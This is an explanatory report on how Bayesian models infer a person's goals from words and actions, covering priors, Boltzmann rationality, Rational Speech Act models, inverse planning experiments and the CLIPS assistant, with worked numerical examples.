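# Priors and rationality assumptions in Bayesian models of intent inference

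## What it means to infer intent with Bayes' rule

Bayesian models of intent inference estimate what a person wants or means from what that person says and does. Cognitive scientists use them to describe how people understand one another, and AI researchers use them to design assistants that follow instructions. Every such model requires assumptions about how likely each possible goal was before the person spoke or acted, and about how a person with a given goal chooses words and actions. An observation then shifts probability towards the goals that would have made it likely.

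Ordinary requests can leave out details that an assistant has to infer. Suppose a person in a maze of locked doors asks a robot, "Can you pass me the red key?", when Keys 1, 2 and 4 are all red. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce CLIPS, a Bayesian assistant that combines a person's words with their movements. An assistant that used only the words could bring any of the three keys. CLIPS brings Key 2 because it fits what the person seems to be trying to do. In another of the paper's examples, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't specify how many. An assistant can infer three of each from the plates only if it assumes that the person is laying the table, that each diner needs a fork and knife,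 and that people put out plates for a reason.

The problem is old in computing. The 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on the Symbolics Lisp Machine called "DWIM" ("Do What I Mean"). A user who had typed something wrong could enter DWIM, and the machine would guess the intended command and be right surprisingly often.

### Bayes' rule for goals

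Call the person whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow the principal. Bayes' rule, applied to the principal's goals, is:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(words, actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before observing the principal's words or actions. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of those words or actions if the principal had that goal. The posterior is the probability of each goal after the observation. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all goals so that the probabilities add up to one.

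The debate is about the inputs to Bayes' rule, not the rule itself, which is a theorem. A designer makes three choices about those inputs.

- The **goal space** is the list of goals that the model allows the principal to have. A goal missing from the list has probability zero, and no observation can raise it.
- The **prior** divides probability among the goals on the list.
- The **rationality model** is the assumed rule that leads from a goal to words or actions. It fixes the likelihood.

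Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state all three explicitly for CLIPS. In their grid puzzle, the possible goals are four coloured gems. The prior is uniform, so each gem starts at 25%. They assume the principal plans approximately well, following a rule described below. If a principal wanted a door open only to let in air, the model would still infer that they wanted a gem, because it includes no other goals.

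A uniform prior is still an assumption, because the probabilities it assigns depend on how the designer lists the possible goals. If the goals are tea and coffee, tea gets 50%. If they are tea, black coffee and white coffee, tea gets 33%, though nothing about the principal has changed.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

Most models do not assume that people always pick the best option. They assume that people pick better options more often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe Boltzmann rationality as the most common such rule in machine learning and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want). A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β, the rationality parameter:

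P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

If two options are worth 2 and 1, then at β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. At β = 5, this rises to 99.3%. At β = 0, the person picks each option equally often, whatever their values, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%.

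Both main families of models use a rule of this form. Rational Speech Act models apply it to a speaker's choice of words, with the parameter usually written α, and inverse planning models apply it to actions.

The same numbers show how much the designer's choices matter. Suppose the principal asks for "the red key", and there are two: one opens the shed and the other the cellar. The words fit both equally well, so they leave the prior where it was. The principal then sets off along the path to the shed. Let the path that suits the principal's goal be worth 2 and the other path 1, since a person might take the less direct path for no special reason. At β = 1, a principal who wants the shed takes the shed path 73% of the time, and one who wants the cellar takes it 27% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors for the shed:

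| Prior for the shed | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 97% |

The words and footsteps are the same in every cell. With a prior of 20% and β = 1, the assistant's best guess is that somebody walking towards the shed wants the cellar, but with β = 5 the same prior has little effect on that guess.

Researchers settled on the Boltzmann rule for several reasons. Varying a single number lets them model anything from random to perfect choice. The odds between two options also don't change when a third is added, which follows from Luce's choice axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report two deeper justifications: the rule is the least informative distribution that meets certain constraints taken from observed behaviour, and it describes an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. They still want alternatives. Under the Boltzmann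 rule, a person's errors are random noise and become rarer as the gap in value between options grows. But psychologists have documented systematic errors: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge very small and very large probabilities, and answer differently when the wording of a choice changes.

### Following instructions without settling ethics

An AI system that used its own judgment to do good would need some account of what is good. A system that follows instructions seems to need far less, which is a large part of its appeal. The alignment researcher Seth Herd made this case in 2024 in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Herd means a self-aware system that pursues goals and keeps learning on its own. He writes that making instruction-following its central goal "doesn't require solving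 ethics to safely launch AGI". People are not close to knowing what they would want an independent AI to do in the far future, and are even less able to specify it precisely. If the AI takes instructions, they can decide the easier near-term matters first and leave the hard ones for later. According to Herd, the system must learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but does not have to learn what they want.

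The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a similar aim in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). His AIs would follow "not just the words but our intent" and would need no inherent love for humanity, but they would have to extend people's intent reasonably to new situations. By the time Herd wrote *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he was more confident that developers would try the approach but had more doubts that it was easy. He wrote that instruction-following was already the de facto primary target, though developers mix it with other training, such as training to refuse harmful requests.

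Herd's examples show how much an assistant has to know to tell what somebody meant. He imagines a good employee whose boss says to increase sales of the X model. The employee will not do this by taking sales from the Y model, because the boss might not want that. The instruction doesn't mention Y, so the employee is relying on a prior about what the boss cares about. In another example, the employee is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but still does not arrange cover for the month without asking. Herd distinguishes here between knowing what the boss wants and being instructed to act on it.

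His remedy for doubt is to have the assistant check with the principal, a target he calls "do what I mean and check". He says this works because a good assistant accurately estimates how uncertain an instruction's meaning is. In Bayesian terms that estimate is the posterior, so it depends on the designer's choices. In the top row of the table, an assistant built with β = 5 has little reason to ask which key the principal wants, while one built with β = 1 has a 27% chance of bringing the wrong key and should ask. Checking usefully returns some of the work to the principal, but it can't replace the designer's assumptions, because they determine when the assistant checks and because the assistant has to interpret the answer too.

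So far, none of this requires a value judgment. The belief that the boss cares about the Y model is a belief about the boss, and it is true or false whether or not the Y model deserves anybody's care. The attraction weakens if some of the assumptions are value judgments. Suppose observation cannot settle which of the principal's choices count as mistakes, so a designer must decide. An assistant meant only to follow instructions would then interpret them using its designer's opinion of how the principal ought to choose. Some of the attraction would remain, because deciding what counts as a slip when somebody fetches a key is a much smaller matter than deciding what the far future should hold, which is the decision Herd hoped to postpone.

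### Three meanings of "normative"

Writers on both sides call these assumptions "normative", and the word has at least three meanings here that are easy to run together.

It can refer to a standard of reasoning that specifies what someone should do, given their goal. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) use it in this sense in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* when they describe probability calculus as "grounded in norms of rational belief formation and action choice". The Boltzmann rule contains such a standard, because it ranks options by how well they serve the goal and treats choosing a lower-ranked one as a lapse. A designer may adopt the standard only to predict behaviour, without thinking that anyone is obliged to meet it. The correct standard is also open to dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in the paper on preferences, that a rational agent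 need not maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

"Normative" can also refer to a judgment about which goals are good or worth serving. Expected utility theory contains no such judgment, as the same paper points out, and a burglar can plan a route to the shed just as well as its owner can. A designer might give burglary a prior of 1% because burglars are rare, or because burglary is wrong. Only the first reason makes the number an estimate of what the principal wants. A designer who objects to burglary can instead have the assistant infer the goal correctly and then refuse to help.

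Finally, the word can refer to a designer's choice that favours some people over others. In the two-key example, suppose that 80% of principals want the cellar, 20% want the shed, and all of them choose paths by the Boltzmann rule at β = 1. An assistant that has the accurate prior and brings the key for the more probable goal will always bring the cellar key. It will be wrong for the 20% of principals who want the shed. With a uniform prior, it would choose the key based on the path, and would be wrong 27% of the time for both groups. The accurate prior produces fewer errors, but they all fall on the minority. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities, but it does not determine how a designer should weigh fewer total errors against a more even distribution of them.

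Researchers and philosophers hold three main views of where the prior and the rationality model come from. On the first, both are empirical claims about people, which data of the right kind can test and correct. Opponents hold that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions, because quite different combinations of goals and habits of choice would produce the same behaviour. They conclude that some judgment about what people ought to do or want has to come from elsewhere. On the third view, norms of reason belong in interpretation from the start, because seeing somebody as having goals at all already involves seeing them as more or less rational.

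## How Rational Speech Acts models recover meaning from words

Rational Speech Acts (RSA) models supply the likelihood when the evidence is something a person said. They treat speaking as a choice among the things the speaker could have said, and assume that the speaker favours words that would lead a listener to the right meaning. A listener can then learn from what the speaker left unsaid. Suppose a table holds several blue things, including the only circle. A speaker who wanted the circle could have asked for "the circle", so a request for "the blue one" is some evidence that they want something else.

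In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners work out unstated meanings by assuming that speakers follow a few rules of conversation, such as being truthful, informative and brief. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions.

### The three layers

In the formulas below, m is a meaning that the speaker might intend and u is an utterance. The bottom layer is a literal listener, L0, who knows what words mean but doesn't consider why people choose them. On hearing u, this listener drops every meaning that u does not fit and keeps the rest in their original proportions:

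L0(m | u) ∝ P0(m) × (1 if u is true of m, 0 if it is not)

P0 is the literal listener's prior, which modellers often make uniform. Degen's (2023) review of the field, *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, notes that the literal listener is only a starting point for the calculation, and nobody claims that such listeners exist.

Next comes a speaker, S, who chooses words with the literal listener in mind:

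S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(m | u) − C(u)))

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to words, with α as the rationality parameter. The value of an utterance is the logarithm of the probability the literal listener would give the intended meaning, minus C(u), the cost of saying it. The logarithm is 0 if the literal listener would be certain of the right meaning and −0.69 if they would give it 50%. It is minus infinity for a word that is false of the intended meaning, so the speaker never uses that word. As Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021) point out in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, even a speaker at α = 0 therefore picks at random only among the true utterances.

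The top layer is a pragmatic listener, L1, who applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L1(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S(u | m)

P(m) is the pragmatic listener's prior, and S(u | m) is the likelihood.

### A blue square, a blue circle and a green square

The standard example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick a particular one and may say one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All four words take equal effort to say, and the literal listener has a uniform prior over the objects.

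On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives the blue square and the blue circle 0.5 each. On hearing "circle", they are certain. A speaker who wants the blue circle therefore does better with "circle". A speaker who wants the blue square has no such word, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. The speaker's choices are:

| The speaker wants | At α = 1 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 0.50, "square" 0.50 | "blue" 0.50, "square" 0.50 |
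| Blue circle | "blue" 0.33, "circle" 0.67 | "blue" 0.06, "circle" 0.94 |
| Green square | "square" 0.33, "green" 0.67 | "square" 0.06, "green" 0.94 |

Now the speaker says "blue". With a uniform prior and α = 1, the pragmatic listener compares the probability that the speaker would say this for the blue square (0.50) with the probability for the blue circle (0.33), and gives the square 0.50 / 0.83 = 0.60. At α = 4, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.06, and the square gets 0.89. The square gets more at a higher α because the speaker chooses the best word more reliably, so not saying "circle" is stronger evidence against the circle.

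The prior can favor a different object from the one the likelihood favors. Suppose the listener thinks people usually want the blue circle, and assigns prior probabilities of 0.2 to the blue square, 0.6 to the blue circle and 0.2 to the green square. At α = 1, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for the blue square and 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 for the blue circle, so the circle is more likely, with a posterior probability of 0.67. At α = 4, the circle's product falls to 0.035, and the blue square becomes more likely, with a posterior probability of 0.74.

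| Probability of the blue square after "blue" | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Prior of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Along the bottom row the word and the prior stay the same, yet the listener reaches for different objects. The only difference is how rational the listener takes the speaker to be. For this set of objects the whole calculation reduces to one line:

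odds of blue square to blue circle = (prior of square / prior of circle) × (1 + 2^α) / 2

With the skewed prior, the listener's interpretation changes from circle to square when α rises above about 2.3. Nothing so far depends on a value judgment. If people want the blue circle three times in five and choose words at α = 1, a listener who picks the circle will be right two times in three. Experiments can test whether people choose words that way.

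### Frank and Goodman's experiment

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant in the final sample completed one trial, with three objects that differed in two of three features (colour, shape and texture). Participants answered by dividing 100 points of bets among the options.

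The 206 people in the speaker group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. The 263 in the listener group were told that someone had used a word such as "blue", and bet on which object that person meant. The remaining 276 did the listener's task with a word they did not know. An unknown word gives no clue to the object, so their bets measured which objects people expected a speaker to mention, whatever the word. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior.

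Setting α to 1 and giving all words the same cost left the model with no parameters to adjust. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speaker group's bets and at 0.99 with the listener group's. Some of the listener predictions were easy because the word fitted only one object or ruled an object out. Without these predictions of 0 and 100, the listener correlation was 0.87. The measured prior alone correlated at only 0.19 with the listeners' bets.

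The evidence about speakers has held up better than the evidence about listeners. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) calculated that only about 17% of the original trials resembled the blue-square example, where reasoning about the speaker favours one of the objects the word fits. They repeated the experiment with 3,374 participants and more trials of that kind. They compared RSA with a simpler model of a listener who rules out the objects the word does not fit and then relies on the prior, which is equivalent to setting α to 0. The simpler model did slightly but significantly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. In the trials that resembled the blue-square example, listeners who heard a colour word split 49% to 51% between the two objects it fitted. In a second experiment with similar pictures, listeners showed the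 predicted preference for colour words, at 64%, but not for shape words.

The speakers in the same study behaved much as RSA models assume. In trials like the blue-square example, a speaker whose object had a uniquely fitting word used that word 94% of the time if it named a shape and 90% if it named a colour. At α = 1 the model predicts 67%. Solving the speaker's formula for α at the observed rates gives values between 3 and 4. The correlation between the model at α = 1 and all the speakers' choices was still 0.93, because a correlation can be high whenever predictions and answers rise and fall together, even if their levels differ. Frank and Goodman's participants spread bets, while these speakers had to pick a single word, which may account for some of the difference.

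A modeller might use α to mean either how reliably speakers choose informative words or how reliably listeners expect them to. In Sikos and colleagues' first experiment, the value for speakers was well above 2.3 and the value for listeners was near 0. With the skewed prior above, these values lead to opposite readings of "blue". The speakers' value is the relevant one for an assistant, because the likelihood describes how principals choose words. Human listeners may be poor guides to that value, and an assistant that imitated them would miss information in principals' word choices.

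### Letting the listener infer more about the speaker

The basic model assumes that the listener knows what the speaker is talking about, why they are speaking and what they take for granted. Modellers can relax this by adding an unknown, x, which the listener infers together with the meaning:

L1(m, x | u) ∝ P(m) × P(x) × S(u | m, x)

In one extension, the listener infers which topic the speaker is addressing. Scontras and colleagues describe a model of exaggeration in which somebody reports paying "a million dollars" for a cup of coffee. The speaker may want to convey the price, their feelings about it, or both. A million-dollar coffee is almost impossible, so somebody conveying annoyance is more likely to choose those words than somebody reporting a price. The listener concludes that the speaker is annoyed and that the coffee cost more than usual. The prior came from participants' ratings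 of how likely various prices were and how likely people were to find each one expensive.

In another model, x is the background the speaker has in mind. A person watches somebody throw 15 marbles into a pool and reports, "Some of the marbles sank." Nearly everyone expects marbles to sink, and a prior that strong should leave the basic listener believing that all of them did. Participants in an experiment by Degen and colleagues still took the sentence to mean that some had not sunk. The researchers explained this by modeling a listener who can doubt the prior and conclude that something about these marbles or this pool is odd. This kind of listener suits an assistant whose principal asks for something unexpected, because the assistant can take the request as evidence that its prior was wrong for this person.

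Speakers can also have goals other than informing. In a model of politeness, x is the weight that the speaker puts on accuracy relative to making the listener feel good. A listener who hears "it's beautiful" about a haircut can infer that the speaker is being kind if they know the haircut is bad, or that the haircut is good if they know the speaker is blunt. The compliment alone is consistent with both explanations, so a listener who knows neither has to rely on their priors over haircuts and speakers.

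In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank say that Rational Speech Acts models also explain irony, metaphor and vagueness when extended to reason about the speaker's goals and use of words. These extensions make the models more flexible, but each needs a list of possible goals or word uses and a prior over that list.

### What the modeller has to choose

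**Alternative utterances.** The inference depends on what the speaker could have said instead. If "circle" is removed from the example, a speaker who wants the blue circle can only say "blue". With a uniform prior, a listener who hears "blue" then assigns the circle a probability of 0.67 at every value of α, whereas before the listener favored the square. If the speaker doesn't know the word "circle", as a small child or somebody new to the language might not, a listener who assumes they do will infer a meaning from its absence that the speaker never intended. RSA doesn't specify which alternatives to include. "It simply is not a theory of alternatives," Degen writes, and she counts this as a strength because researchers can compare different lists against data. An experimenter can restrict participants to a few words, whereas a principal can say anything. Degen names scaling up as one of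 the main challenges for the framework, along with the limits of human cognition and the way people build up a sentence's meaning from its parts as they hear it.

If "circle" has a cost of 0.69 and the other words have none, the cost cancels the advantage of the clearer word for a speaker who means the blue circle. The speaker is then as likely to say "blue" as "circle", and a listener with a uniform prior learns nothing from the choice. Modellers often base costs on an utterance's length or on how common its words are. Scontras and colleagues suggest that some differences reflect how easily a word comes to mind. They would not multiply these differences by α, since a more rational speaker has no reason to prefer whatever comes to mind first.

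Frank and Goodman measured their prior, and later researchers have found other ways to do so. Modellers must also decide whether the literal listener shares the prior, and Degen finds that published models differ on this. The decision can matter as much as α. With the skewed prior and α = 4, the blue square won with a probability of 0.74. If the literal listener has the same skewed prior, the blue circle wins with 0.92. The speaker now expects the listener to think of the circle on hearing "blue", so "blue" becomes a reasonable way to ask for the circle and a poor way to ask for the square. In practice, the question is whether a principal knows what the assistant already expects of them.

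Scontras and colleagues see no independent grounds for choosing the rationality parameter α. Researchers usually fit it to data, and most published values lie between 0 and 20. Experimenters can't easily vary it, because participants who hear that a speaker is irrational may draw other conclusions about that speaker. Using a single value also means modeling all speakers as equally rational. Mayn's dissertation on differences in people's pragmatic abilities examines how listeners adjust their interpretations to the speaker's competence.

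The model can have more than three layers of reasoning. A second speaker can choose words for the pragmatic listener, a second pragmatic listener can reason about that speaker, and so on. With a uniform prior and α = 1, one more round raises the probability of the blue square from 0.60 to 0.64. Raising α to 1.32 instead of adding the round has the same effect. Scontras and colleagues report that the same trade-off occurs with experimental data, so depth and α are not separately identifiable.

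Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, worked out what the extra rounds do in general. Other researchers had conjectured that each round makes communication more successful. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that the rounds instead push up a different quantity:

G = H(U | M) + α × E[V]

E[V] is the average value of the speaker's utterances, given how the listener interprets them. H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choice of words once the meaning is fixed, which measures how random that choice is. Zaslavsky and colleagues treat randomness as saved effort, because finding exactly the right word takes effort. In their analysis, α sets how much successful communication counts relative to saving effort. Each new speaker or listener raises G or leaves it unchanged. A new listener never lowers E[V], but a new speaker may lower it to save effort,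 so communication can get worse as the reasoning gets deeper. In a simulation with three meanings and three words, E[V] rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

They also proved that α = 1 is a turning point in a simple case where all meanings are equally likely, there are as many words as meanings, words have no costs, and every word fits every meaning at least slightly. Below 1, the speaker who maximises G chooses words at random and conveys nothing. Above 1, that speaker uses a separate word for each meaning. When words are strictly true or false, as in the blue-square example, the speaker usually cannot become completely uninformative. Still, α = 1, the value Frank and Goodman used, is not a neutral default for a modeller who adds more rounds.

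The same paper proposes a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message of limited length. Its speaker minimises the information that words carry about meanings, for a given level of success, and has no built-in preference for random wording. Suppose a speaker describing one of several faces can also use the word "friend", which fits all of them. At α = 0.5, the ordinary RSA speaker uses every word about equally often, while the variant's speaker always says "friend". The two models fitted listeners' choices from an earlier experiment with faces about equally well. RSA reached a correlation of 0.98 at its best fit, with α = 0.9 and one round of reasoning, and the variant reached 0.97 with α = 1.2 and five rounds. The choices are therefore weak evidence of how rational the listeners took speakers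 to be, or how many steps they reasoned through.

The model assumes that the speaker is cooperative. The speaker's formula rewards only the listener's correct understanding, minus the effort of speaking. This suits a principal giving an instruction, who usually gains from being understood. It is less suited to someone who is bluffing or sparing another person's feelings, which is why the politeness model changes the formula. The formula also rules out slips of the tongue. If a principal who wants the blue circle says "green" by mistake, the listener gives the blue circle a probability of zero, however high its prior and however low α. A low α allows speakers to choose unhelpfully vague words, but not false ones. Modellers can allow for mistakes by letting a word fit an object to a degree, instead of being simply true or false of it. They then have to decide how much error to allow, which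 determines how readily a listener sets aside what a person said in favour of what that person probably wanted.

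## How inverse planning recovers goals from actions and instructions

People also reveal their goals through their actions. Somebody who walks past the shed and starts down the cellar steps probably wants something from the cellar, even if they haven't said so. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how a nearly rational person with that goal would act, and from that how probable the observed action would be. That probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

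To work out how somebody would act, the observer needs a model of the world: the states it can be in, the actions available in each state, and the cost of each action. Researchers call this a Markov decision problem. For any goal, a planning program can then calculate Q, the total cost of reaching the goal if the person takes a particular action now and the cheapest route afterwards. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of the action:

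P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × Q)

The exponent has a minus sign because Q is a cost, so a lower Q makes an action more likely.

### One step and two goals

Suppose a person wants either A or B and can step left or right. Stepping left gives a total cost of 3 if the goal is A and 5 if it is B, and stepping right reverses these costs. At β = 1, someone who wants A steps left with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.88, and someone who wants B does so with probability 0.12. If the priors are equal and the person steps left, the posterior for A is therefore 0.88.

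| Probability of A after one step left | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.5 for A | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Prior of 0.1 for A | 0.14 | 0.45 |

With a prior of 0.1 and β = 1, B remains slightly more likely because the low prior outweighs the evidence from the step, as it did in the two-key example. If each further step to the left has the same costs, it multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(2β). At β = 1 this factor is 7.4, so an observer who began at 0.1 favours A after two steps. At β = 0.2 the factor is only 1.5, and the same observer needs six steps. A poor prior therefore matters less the longer the observer can wait, but an assistant often has to help before the person has taken many steps.

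The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the units of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. Values of β from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies measure cost in the same way.

The corresponding problem in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function represents what somebody wants by giving a numerical value to each state or action. Goal inference is the special case in which the reward depends on reaching a particular state, and the observer usually learns from a single episode instead of a large set of demonstrations.

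### Do people read movements this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea on human observers. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of a circle moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

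The paper opens with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started the next. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation. All three used the Boltzmann rule and differed only in the goals they allowed. In the first, the agent had a single fixed goal, so an odd turn could only be noise. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the agent could have one stop to make before its final goal. They also tested a simple rule of thumb that took the goal to be whatever the agent had last moved towards.

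In a second experiment, 16 new participants saw longer paths and judged in hindsight which goal the circle had had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw one or more complete paths and predicted whether the alien, starting from somewhere new, would go straight to its goal or take a detour through a particular square. These are the correlations between each model and participants' average judgments:

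| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb, which considers only the last move, did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths led clearly toward one goal. It failed in mazes with a gap in the wall. When the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps fitted both goals equally well. An alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this judgment because it compares the path taken with the paths available.

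The best value of β depended on which goals the model allowed. For the same judgments in the first experiment, it was 0.5 in the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 in the model where goals could change. If two options differ in value by 2, a person at β = 0.5 takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person at β = 2 takes it 98% of the time. The model with one fixed goal needed the lower β because it could explain detours only as noise. If a designer leaves errands off the list of goals, people who run them will therefore look careless under the model.

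Data can help to choose which kinds of goal to consider. For each experiment, Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of all the paths under each model, without using participants' ratings. The paths were most probable under the model with changing goals in the first two experiments, and under the model with a stop on the way in the third. In each experiment, the same model also best matched the participants. So an observer who starts with several kinds of goal can learn which kind fits the behaviour, but someone still has to specify the kinds.

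These results are evidence about observers, and only indirectly about the people they observe. The experimenters designed the aliens' paths, so participants' inferences could not be checked against real goals. A high correlation means that people interpret movement as if it were nearly rational. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation may be simpler than how people actually act, just as intuitive physics is simpler than real physics. They also list assumptions they had not tested directly: that costs depend on distance, agents choose actions according to expected value, and actions have their intended effects. Observers' assumptions may also shift easily. All the models fitted best at a lower β in the hindsight experiment than in the first, possibly because the instructions told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

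All the aliens could see the whole maze, but a real person may walk to a cupboard because they wrongly believe the plates are in it. An observer who considers only goals would have to treat the trip as noise or as a wish for something else in the cupboard. Later models infer beliefs and goals together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, keeps the goal prior and the Boltzmann rule but calculates costs from what the person believes about the state of the world. The modeller then also needs an account of how people form beliefs.

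### Adding instructions

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) combines the two families of models. An outside observer watches a human and a robot work together in a maze of coloured doors and keys, where the human wants one of four gems. The human gives an instruction at the start, and then both move. In principle, the observer would have to consider what the human thinks the robot thinks, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoid this by treating the pair as one agent with a shared goal and a joint plan, part of which the human states in the instruction. They admit this is peculiar, since partners who already shared a plan would have no reason to announce it, but defend it as a workable simplification.

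In one maze, the human can reach the green gem without help. The red gem is closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to a blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before anybody moves, the model's inferences and the participants' judgments both favour the yellow and blue gems as the goal. A person who wanted the green gem would not have asked for help, and one who wanted the red gem would have asked about the red door.

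Half of the 120 participants saw the instructions. The model's judgments correlated with participants' judgments at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Before the first move, participants who had read the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who had not. By the end, both groups averaged above 0.9, so in these scenes the instruction mainly helped observers identify the goal earlier.

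Ying and colleagues fitted one parameter to these judgments, the temperature (1/β). The correlation stayed high over a wide range of temperatures and fell only when the assumed behaviour became very noisy. The model is therefore robust as an account of human judgment, but its agreement with human observers does little to determine the right β for an assistant. They also found, informally, that small departures from efficient behaviour, such as a human standing idle for a few extra turns, could disrupt the inference.

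### How CLIPS works

CLIPS, the assistant described at the start of this report, uses much the same model, but it is part of the team and has to act as well as observe.

The assistant starts with a uniform prior over goals, which are the four gems in the maze or 6 to 12 tasks in a simulated household. In the maze, it also assigns equal probability to four sets of action costs, which represent different ways the human principal might want to share the work. All four make picking up a key five times as costly for the human as for the robot. They differ in whether the human's other actions cost extra and whether unlocking doors is costly for the robot.

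For each possible goal and set of costs, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the human principal and the robot assistant. The plan follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q now the estimated cost of reaching the goal after a given pair of actions, one by each party. CLIPS assumes that the principal has such a plan in mind, carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest.

To link the plan to words, CLIPS runs the plan forward several steps and keeps only the actions people are likely to mention, such as handing over a key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose these kinds of action by hand. CLIPS turns a random selection of up to three of the remaining actions (four in the household) into a command in a simple formal language. A language model, shown a few examples of commands with matching sentences, then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the principal's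 words. CLIPS adds up these estimates over all the commands the plan could have produced. "Can you pass me the red key?" gets a high likelihood under a plan in which the robot hands over a red key, and a low one under a plan that needs only blue keys.

This speaker is simpler than the one in Rational Speech Acts models because it mentions useful parts of its plan without choosing those that would best distinguish the plan from others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident about which wording a person would use.

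To update its beliefs, CLIPS multiplies the probability of each goal and plan by the likelihood of what the principal said and by the likelihood of each action the principal took.

Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to the blue gem and 40% to the green gem. After unlocking Door 2, reaching the blue gem would cost 4 and reaching the green gem would cost 20. After unlocking Door 3, reaching either gem would cost 6. The expected costs are 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4 for Door 2 and 6 for Door 3, so the assistant unlocks Door 3, even though Door 2 is better for the likelier goal. In a test problem with the same structure but different numbers, CLIPS unlocked the door that led to both gems. A variant that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursued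 only that goal unlocked the riskier door 66% of the time. Averaging costs is the designer's decision about what counts as good help, separate from the inference about what the principal wants.

### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

An outside observer can infer the goal from both partners' actions, because both are following the joint plan, but the assistant cannot use its own actions as evidence in the same way. Suppose the principal wants either a green gem, which needs no help, or a blue gem, for which the assistant must fetch a key. The assistant waits with probability 0.9 under the plan for green and 0.1 under the plan for blue. At first it is unsure which gem the principal wants, so it waits. If it counted its own waiting as evidence, one turn would multiply the odds of green by 9 and two turns by 81. Its own inaction would soon make it nearly certain that the principal needed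 no help.

The mistake is to treat the assistant's action as a product of the principal's plan. The assistant chose to wait by its own decision rule, when it didn't know the plan, so its waiting gives no evidence about the goal. CLIPS therefore leaves the probability of its own actions out of the update and includes only the probability of the principal's actions. Its designers write this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which marks a variable as set from outside rather than observed. They note that some earlier models of cooperation did not make this correction.

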